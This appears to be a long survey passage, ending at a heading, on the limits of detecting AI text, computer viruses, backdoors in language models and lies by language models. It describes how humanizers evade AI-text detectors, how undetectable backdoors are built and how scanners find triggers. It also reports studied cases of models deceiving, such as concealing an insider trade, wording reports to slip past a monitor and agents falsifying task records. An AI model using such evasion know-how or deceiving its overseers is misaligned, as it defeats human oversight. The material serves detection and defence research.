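The detectors missed more AI text when the models imitated a particular writer. Epoch gave each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing, missing 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific pieces. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

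Finding no false positives in 495 human passages would put the true rate below about 0.6% if the passages were independent. But each author contributed five passages, and a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge the others. If errors cluster completely by author, the effective sample size is 99 and the limit rises to about 3%. Successful professional writers may also be easier to recognise as human than students are.

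Originality.ai's error rate on human writing can depend heavily on which texts are tested. The detector flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch's test but only 0.25% of the human novel excerpts in the Chicago study, even with a threshold tuned to catch AI novels. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, it recognised all the human texts. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram did too, while other detectors got every text wrong. It also notes that a tool tuned to avoid false accusations isn't necessarily good at catching AI.

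### Text that a person and an AI wrote together

Most of the critical work of 2026 is about mixed or edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three other versions of each abstract: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article.

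At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, and GPTZero missed about 15%. GPTZero did much better in Epoch's test, perhaps because Epoch's passages were about 500 words and these abstracts averaged about 180.

The results are harder to interpret for abstracts that Gemini only rewrote. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. At these rates, Pangram would catch most violators at a university that bans all AI rewriting, but it would also flag most students who polish their own work with AI at a university that allows it. Karr and colleagues distinguish these two interpretations and note that their instructions to Gemini went beyond correcting grammar.

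These results also weaken Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that a strict cap on false positives would let students use AI for light help without being flagged. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts at a threshold that produced no false positives on the originals. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of rewritten recent abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%. A draft in which AI corrected a few commas might still go unflagged, but a higher threshold does not reliably separate AI-polished drafts from fully generated ones.

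Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, which they contrast with advertised false positive rates of under 1%. But they acknowledge that some of the abstracts were probably written with AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. The rates were far higher in theology than in chemistry (27% against 2% for Pangram). Karr and colleagues associate high scores with long and academic words. Style alone is a weak explanation, however, because neither detector flagged any older abstracts in the four fields. Either AI use spread unevenly across disciplines, or writing in some of them has changed. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its service.

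Other studies found similar trouble with mixed authorship:

- *Hybrid texts.* Hadra et al. (2026) asked Turnitin and Originality.ai to sort 192 texts into human, AI and hybrid. Their overall accuracy was 61% and 69%, but Turnitin recognised only 31% of the hybrid texts and Originality.ai 2%. The published averages imply that Originality.ai correctly sorted about 89% of the texts in the other two categories and Turnitin about 61%.
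- *The amount of AI text.* Lucky Atamhenwan gave Turnitin 81 essays, and it flagged none of the fully human ones, as Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*. But it tended to overstate minor use of AI and may have understated heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).
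- *The label "mixed".* *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that nobody can test detectors under real conditions, because the true origin of a student's text is unknown. The study of admissions essays partly answers this objection for false positives, since applicants whose essays date from before ChatGPT could hardly have used a chatbot. Those essays can't show how detectors treat people whose style has since changed through reading AI text, or how many AI essays a detector misses. The researchers say they could not estimate the number missed among their applicants.

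### Writers who try to avoid detection

The Chicago study and the study of academic abstracts appear to contradict each other about humanizers. In the Chicago study, Pangram missed at most 5% of the AI passages after StealthGPT had rewritten them. In the other study, after another humanizer, Undetectable AI, had rewritten abstracts that Gemini wrote or revised, Pangram missed more than 96% of them and GPTZero missed about 96% or more.

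Both results can be correct. The studies used different humanizers, different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text, and neither study varied these one at a time. A claim that a detector is "robust to humanizers" therefore holds only for the humanizers tested. One humanizer that evades the detector refutes the general claim, because someone determined to cheat can choose that one.

Neither study measured whether the rewritten text was still usable. One of the StealthGPT examples in Jabarian and Imas cites a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which does not appear in the original AI text. A teacher who checks the facts may catch a student who hands in such a passage, even if the detector does not. Karr and colleagues also note that a low score does not measure quality.

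Karr and colleagues conclude that someone who openly polishes a draft with AI is more likely to be punished than someone who generates the whole text and then disguises it. This is true of the tools they tested, if the institution punishes people based on a detector's score.

Vendors have a commercial interest in both detecting AI text and evading detection. According to Karr and colleagues, GPTZero advertises a false positive rate of 0.08%, about a ninth of what the Chicago study measured for an earlier version. Undetectable AI promises a refund if a detector catches its output, and also advertises its own detector as over 99% accurate.

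### Are second-language writers still at risk?

The studies with the lowest error rates do not show whether detectors are still biased against second-language writers. Epoch tested writing by well-known authors, Karr and colleagues did not separate out multilingual writers, and the Chicago study broke its results down by type of text, not by type of writer. Hadra et al. did include students of English as a foreign language. They found that Originality.ai did better on professional writing than on student writing, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

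Comparing groups of writers also has a weakness, because the groups may differ in topic and purpose as well as in command of English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids this by comparing 135,389 academic documents before and after professional language editing. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, and for 7 detectors the changes were large enough to matter in practice. So polishing the English doesn't reliably lower a writer's AI score, and a bias found in one detector may not exist in another.

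A broader review appeared in the journal *Discover Education* in October 2026. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports that the review examined 90 studies from 2020 to 2026 and found false positives, problems linked to language differences and large variation between detectors. The article gives no combined error rate and does not separate old detectors from new ones. Studies going back to 2020 will include tools that companies have since replaced or withdrawn, so the review's overall findings could be accurate for the literature but not for the best current products. The article also links the words "AI detector" to the website of ZeroGPT, a company that offers one.

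### Which claims from 2023 have held up?

Detectors can reliably tell AI text from human text in unedited passages of a few hundred words, contrary to the claim that no detector could. The detectors tested in 2023 did not work, but later ones did. Better models have so far not reduced detectors to guessing in ordinary use, despite the forecast that they would. In Epoch's test, at least 99% of the text that strong 2026 models wrote in response to plain requests was recognisable as AI text. By the 2023 theorem, this means that the text overlapped very little with the human passages.

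The claim that a motivated writer can evade detection is still true. In an article that *Fortune* republished, the statistician Tewari (2025) argues that detectors have to be publicly available to be useful, which lets evaders study them. Tewari expects detectors to gain no lasting advantage. The success of Undetectable AI supports this, although Pangram's resistance to StealthGPT shows that some attempts at evasion fail.

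A detector's score still can't prove misconduct. Schnell distinguishes between judging that a text resembles machine writing, finding out how it was produced, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. The best detectors have become good at judging resemblance. Even Turnitin advises teachers not to discipline students based on its results alone, according to MercoPress.

Epoch's figures are for models available in June 2026 and may not hold for later ones. Detectors learn from examples of AI text, so they can miss a new model's text until their makers retrain them. Companies can also update a detector without notice, so Epoch recorded the exact version of each one. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators impose on banks, so that users can reset their thresholds as models and detectors change.

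## What do proofs of undetectable viruses and backdoors rule out?

Computer scientists have been proving limits on detecting computer viruses since the 1980s. Newer proofs, from 2022 onwards, concern backdoors in AI models. The proofs are sound, but each rules out something narrower than detection in general. Virus scanners became very effective without contradicting the oldest proof, and scanners for language models already find many of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them.

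### Cohen's theorem

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can inspect every other program and pick out the viruses without error. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that D is a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong.
2. A virus writer can put a copy of D inside a new program, which Cohen named "contradictory-virus".
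3. When the new program runs, it first uses D to examine itself.
4. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
6. D makes an error either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Evans takes an arbitrary program, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final instruction to infect a file. The modified program behaves as a virus only if the original program stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist.

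The theorem covers every possible detector and needs no unproved assumption, but it rules out only perfect detection. Every detector must get at least one program wrong, but the proof doesn't establish how often it will err on the viruses in circulation. Evans notes that a detector can easily avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. Cohen also saw that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, and that any particular detector can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to catch many viruses.

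Limiting the size of programs avoids the contradiction but does not make perfect detection practical. A real computer has finite memory, so a detector could in theory simulate a program until it stopped or repeated an earlier state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states. Spinellis proved that reliably detecting some realistic viruses is NP-complete, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which is an open question.

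### Why virus scanners became useful anyway

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how scanners improved. The first scanners searched files for signatures, short sequences of instructions that appeared in every copy of a known virus. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus differently in each copy, so scanners looked for the decryption routine, which stayed the same. Polymorphic viruses then generated a new decryption routine for each infection, with far too many variants to list.

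These viruses had to decrypt themselves to run, and antivirus companies used this to detect them. A scanner could run a suspect program on a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and search the simulated memory for the decrypted virus. The scanner still needed a rule for when to stop, which is a practical form of the halting problem. According to Nachenberg, running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for most users. Stopping after 15 instructions could miss some.

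In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 consumer antivirus products with an internet connection recognised an average of 96.8% of 10,000 recent malicious files by scanning them. The testers then ran the files that the scans had missed, and the products blocked most of them because of their behaviour, which raised average protection to 99.79%.

The products also raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each. AV-Comparatives does not give the number of clean files, so these counts can't give false positive rates. The malicious files were common threats to ordinary users. A high score on them is compatible with Cohen's theorem, which allows a virus writer to target one particular scanner.

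Cohen and Evans disagree about whether the theorem also applies to defences that watch a program's behaviour. Cohen argues that precise detection by behaviour is impossible too, because harmful behaviour may depend on particular inputs, and recognising those inputs is as hard as recognising a virus. Evans replies that a defence can intervene while the program is running, and sees no theoretical reason it could not be perfect. Both arguments can be right, because blocking a harmful action as it happens does not require predicting it. The remaining difficulty is defining harmful actions so that the defence does not also block useful ones.

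### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor in an AI model can be harder to find than a virus because the model is a large collection of numbers rather than readable instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a customer, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. A malicious trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get the answer they want by slightly changing any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

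The researchers call such a backdoor undetectable if the model is computationally indistinguishable from one an honest trainer would have produced. Any test that runs in polynomial time is then almost equally likely to flag a backdoored model and an honestly trained one.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the customer can examine. A customer with black-box access can submit inputs and see the answers, while one with white-box access can also see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

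The black-box result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature lets the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that others can check but not forge. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid hidden signature. Without the key, a customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Someone who can read the model could still find the backdoor by noticing the part that checks signatures.

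The white-box results remove that weakness, but only for two simple kinds of model. The first passes data through randomly chosen waves, called random Fourier features, and fits a classifier to the result. The second is a random neural network with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones.

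Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the trainer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The four results need different assumptions:

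| Models covered | What the detector may examine | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Classifiers using random Fourier features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy data, is hard; this follows if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random networks with one hidden layer | Weights and random numbers | Sparse PCA, a search for a faint pattern in a few variables, is hard; the researchers base this on the average-case hardness of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph |
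| Any neural network obfuscated before release | Weights and architecture | One-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

The obfuscation result compares a backdoored model with an honest model that its trainer also obfuscated, so it gives no guarantee about a model whose trainer releases ordinary weights. A customer could refuse obfuscated weights. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a way to backdoor language models, but it also requires a method for hiding messages in text. They call their constructions purely theoretical. None of these proofs shows that an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model trained and released in the usual way.

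### No detector for every attacker

The proofs about undetectable backdoors apply to detectors with limited computing power. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, found a limit that remains even with unlimited computing power. In their set-up, an attacker may replace part of the training data before someone trains a model on it in the normal way. The detector has the trained model and some clean data, but no information about what the attacker's data would look like.

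If there are infinitely many possible data samples, it is provable that no backdoor detector works against every attacker. For each detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This holds even if the detector has access to all the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

A simple attack shows why. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in the clean data. The attacker secretly picks a tenth of all possible images at random and draws replacements only from that list. The total variation distance between the replacements and the clean data is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. But each replacement looks like an ordinary image, and the only clue for someone without the list is that images repeat slightly more often. When the number of possible images is enormous, repeats almost never occur.

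When the number of possible samples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum amount of training data. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, a detector needs more than 10⁹⁴⁰ training images to have an error rate of at most 10% against every attack whose data is at a distance of at least 0.9. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables of data.

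By contrast, a detector that knows what the attacker's data looks like can be reliable if it has enough training samples. If the attacker replaces 10% of the training data and the distance is again 0.9, each training sample comes from a distribution at a distance of 0.09 from the clean one. By the counting argument that Chakraborty and colleagues used for AI text, 2,000 samples are enough to bring the chance of error below 0.1%. But this calculation assumes access to the training data, and someone who downloads a model usually has only the model.

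In practice, every successful detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its developers state it. The theorem is also broader than the practical problem, because its definition of a backdoor attack includes any sufficiently unusual replacement data, even data that would not teach the model any useful hidden behaviour. Attackers who need a working trigger have fewer options and may leave traces that the theorem's worst-case attackers would not.

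### What scanners for language models have achieved

Scanners look for such traces. The largest test programme was TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, and was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

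Trigger inversion is harder for language models. A classifier of film reviews has only a few possible outputs, so a scanner can try each as the attacker's goal. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length. Their scanner, BAIT, therefore searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Backdoor training links the words of that response so strongly that once the first word appears, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability.

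Reese and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. In one TrojAI round it scored 1.00, and it did so again on a revised set of models at its first attempt, without tuning. But the backdoors in these tests made the models produce fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, different each time, may have no single response for BAIT to find.

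Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another scanner, which needs access to the weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It exploits three traces:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets them to reproduce fragments of it, sometimes including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the other words, and its output becomes much less random.
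- Incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner need not find the exact wording.

AI News reports that this scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote vulnerable code when triggered. Because the samples are small, the true detection rate for fixed-response models could be from about 74% to 95%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 92% of the models the scanner flagged would be clean even with a false positive rate of 1%. Pichler and colleagues found that almost no earlier studies of backdoor defences had reported false positive rates.

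The Microsoft scanner also outperformed BAIT in this comparison, although BAIT had perfect scores in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues found more generally that detectors can overfit to the models in a particular round.

Studies disagree about how inexact a trigger can be and still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's finding, since alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found less tolerance for variation in a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases could still help an investigator find the real trigger, but a scanner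 that reports only phrases that set off the behaviour would discard them.

Conversely, an input that produces bad behaviour need not be a planted trigger. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, analysed a 2023 competition in which contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers. They were much better at finding inputs that produced those outputs than at recovering the triggers the organisers had planted. Reese and colleagues describe a related source of false positives, "natural trojans", weaknesses that a clean model develops by learning misleading shortcuts from its training data.

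These successes don't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because researchers planted most of the test backdoors more crudely, by altering training data. Attackers can also adapt without cryptography. One TrojAI team designed GRASP, a training method that makes triggers harder to find by the usual search, and it evaded scanners that rely on that search. Reese and colleagues conclude that triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Microsoft recommends using its own scanner only as part of a wider defence.

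### How a conditional proof ages

Unlike Cohen's theorem, a conditional proof can lose its force even if nobody finds a mistake in it, because its assumption may turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Impossibility results that depended on the conjecture lost their support, but this did not make them false, because the refutation did not supply the algorithms they had ruled out.

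None of the backdoor proofs in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The news about lattices that followed in November is more relevant to those proofs. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and many modern encryption systems depend on the difficulty of problems such as finding a very short step between two of its points. Structured lattices, unlike unstructured ones, have algebraic patterns that make encryption faster but may also help an attacker.

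CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers dated 30 November, explains how the new results affect each kind. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems whose running time grows much more slowly than experts had expected. CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. For unstructured lattices, Anthropic reported no better attack on any mainstream system, using either quantum or ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened their theoretical foundations.

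The proof about random Fourier features depends on worst-case problems on unstructured lattices, which lack the special algebraic structure that the new algorithm exploits. The November results make the proof's assumption slightly more credible. The proof about networks with one hidden layer depends on a problem about graphs, so results about lattices don't directly affect it.

The black-box result is harder to undermine, because it needs only one secure signature scheme, and a trainer can choose which. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A malicious trainer could therefore replace a broken signature scheme with one from those standards.

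An attack can also weaken a guarantee in theory long before it matters in practice. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithm has an advantage only for structured lattices far larger than those in use. CIRG estimates that using it to break even the smallest standard systems would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

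Detection can also become practical while the theorem still holds. The running time of Anthropic's algorithm grows faster than any polynomial, so a similar algorithm for unstructured lattices would not formally refute the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. But if it were fast enough, it could make some backdoors detectable at realistic sizes. Someone who relies on a proof of undetectability needs to know how much computation detection would take for the actual model, as well as whether the theorem holds.

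Confidence in an assumption also depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. CIRG regards the failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence of their security. It asks AI companies to report which attacks they tried, how much effort they made and which systems resisted.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer might be able to disable a backdoor even if it is undetectable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered several methods and showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows how much a backdoored input may differ from the original. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design the backdoor to withstand it.

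In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that some backdoors can be removed without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. For example, suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out, and all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

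The same idea works on a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. For example, if they are a linear function of the input, a defender can compute the answer for one input from the model's answers to several random ones. An attacker may control how the model responds to the original input, but cannot control which random inputs the defender chooses. Adding noise lacks this advantage because it tests only inputs close to the original, where an attacker can corrupt all the answers.

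The paper gives two kinds of guarantee:

- *Global mitigation* produces a complete clean model. It works if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The result is almost indistinguishable, in total variation distance, from a model produced without any influence from the suspect one.
- *Local mitigation* produces a clean answer for one input at a time, which can be much cheaper. It works if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. With high probability, the answer differs by at most a small amount from the one a clean model would give.

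Both need only the suspect model's answers, not its weights. They also make no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The model must be accurate on typical inputs, which the customer can check with test data.

The guarantees are that the answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Individual answers can still be wrong, so a loan applicant could receive a wrong decision, but the attacker could not have arranged it.

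The main limit is that the method requires knowing something about the pattern of correct answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. To be useful, the method must also use fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. Decision trees and polynomials are far simpler than the tasks people give language models, and nobody has shown that those tasks have a pattern the method could use. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually protect real systems.

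For current models, removing a backdoor usually begins with detecting it. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers in language classifiers and used them to reduce the success rate of attacks from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

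## Can a detector catch a language model lying?

Lie detectors for language models often catch lies that researchers tell a model to produce, but most do badly on lies that researchers train into it. Both findings are less certain than they look, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and researchers have no reliable way to establish that.

### Lying and strategic deception

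Lying is saying something one believes to be false. Strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues define it, overlaps with lying, but a model can deceive without lying, for example by leaving a failure out of a report. It can also state a known falsehood in a short story without trying to mislead anyone.

Lying also differs from being wrong. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who doesn't believe that the Earth goes round the Sun but writes that it does in order to seem informed. The sentence is true, but the writer is being deceptive. A model that sincerely repeats a common mistake is not lying, so checking whether its statements are true isn't enough to tell whether it is lying.

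Researchers need a way to tell what a model believes. Liars' Bench is a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the collection treats a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Smith and colleagues use a broader test, under which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. In both cases, researchers use the model's behaviour at other times to infer what it believes when it lies.

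### Three kinds of detector

Probes read the model's activations. In the best-known version, researchers place each of a set of simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, then fit a linear classifier to the difference in activations. To score a new answer, they average the classifier's output over the answer's tokens. The probe takes almost no compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

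Other detectors use follow-up questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and trained a classifier on the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". In a hybrid method called Did-You-Lie, Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied and apply a probe to its activations as it answers. The training examples include models that admit to lying and models that deny it, so the probe can't rely on the answer alone.

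The third kind is a judge, a separate language model that reads the transcript. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read that too. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro grade, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model was lying, and they counted grades of 8 or more as lies. They hid the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) from the judge because it might have contained an order to lie.

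### The 96% result and its correction

The most encouraging result came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that their probes caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper's method and its released code. The probe scores whole responses, so its threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled individual token scores from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

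The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector that catches 73% of lies at a 1% false positive rate could be useful, but if one response in 1,000 were a lie, about 93% of its flags would be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes to the method could greatly affect the share of lies caught.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsified something during a task. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, from which the bell-curve model would predict a true positive rate of about 70% at a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate was 18.9%, and it rose to 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate.

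How many lies a detector catches also depends on which honest answers are used to set its threshold. Researchers often use answers to everyday requests, which may look nothing like honest answers given under pressure. Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers within each test. The six detectors they evaluated this way caught at most 47% of the lies on any of four models.

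### Why trustworthy examples are scarce

All these figures are reliable only if researchers labelled the lies correctly. Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the labels when the target is strategic deception.

First, deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Other cases are less clear. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding its reasons or only have acquired a habit of wording. To find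 out, researchers would have to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes with what the target of the deception believes.

A second difficulty is that the model may be role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it as fiction, describing its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may not have been deceiving anyone, just as an author who writes dialogue for a liar isn't deceiving the reader.

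The same doubt affects a well-known stock-trading test, in which a model playing a trading bot acts on an insider tip and then conceals this from its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that chance plays a part, because models choose words partly at random. Once made, the trade becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so a deceptive story can follow without any earlier intention to deceive.

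The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and usually kept saying so even when they told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request got Gemini to give its real identity. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false statement was honest.

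One could reply that a false report does harm whether it comes from strategy or reflex. Smith and colleagues accept this, but argue that developers can find and correct many simpler kinds of deception with ordinary behavioural tests. A strategic deceiver might behave well during those tests, so detecting strategic deception matters more. They object to the examples available so far, but don't claim that the task is impossible.

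### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete.

One option is to look for statements the model knows are false and ignore its intent. This gives researchers many more examples, but the same difficulties return, because a false answer can be a reflex, it is unclear whether false statements in fiction count, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. Such a detector would also miss deception by omission.

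Researchers could instead use a model's written reasoning to label its responses. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector picks up deception or only talk about deception. More capable models may also learn to deceive without writing anything down.

Researchers could also give a model a known belief by training it on documents that present the belief as fact, then train it to lie about that belief. The first step doesn't always work, especially for implausible beliefs, so they still have to check what the model believes. This check gets harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief. Choosing beliefs that affect other behaviour partly solves this problem. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman may reveal this by using feminine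 forms when it translates the user's words into French.

Researchers could also study deception that arises without a contrived test. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But real behaviour usually has several possible explanations, and in November 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Better candidates have appeared since then. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute as a case of a model manipulating real people to advance its objectives. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believed and intended.

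The last workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they also catch strategic ones. They might, but a company would need evidence of that before pausing a product because of a detector's warning, and gathering that evidence requires the missing examples of strategic lies.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that model wins more than half its games, the detector is probably helping. The researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector could learn to recognise which player has the liar's role instead of detecting lies.

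### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

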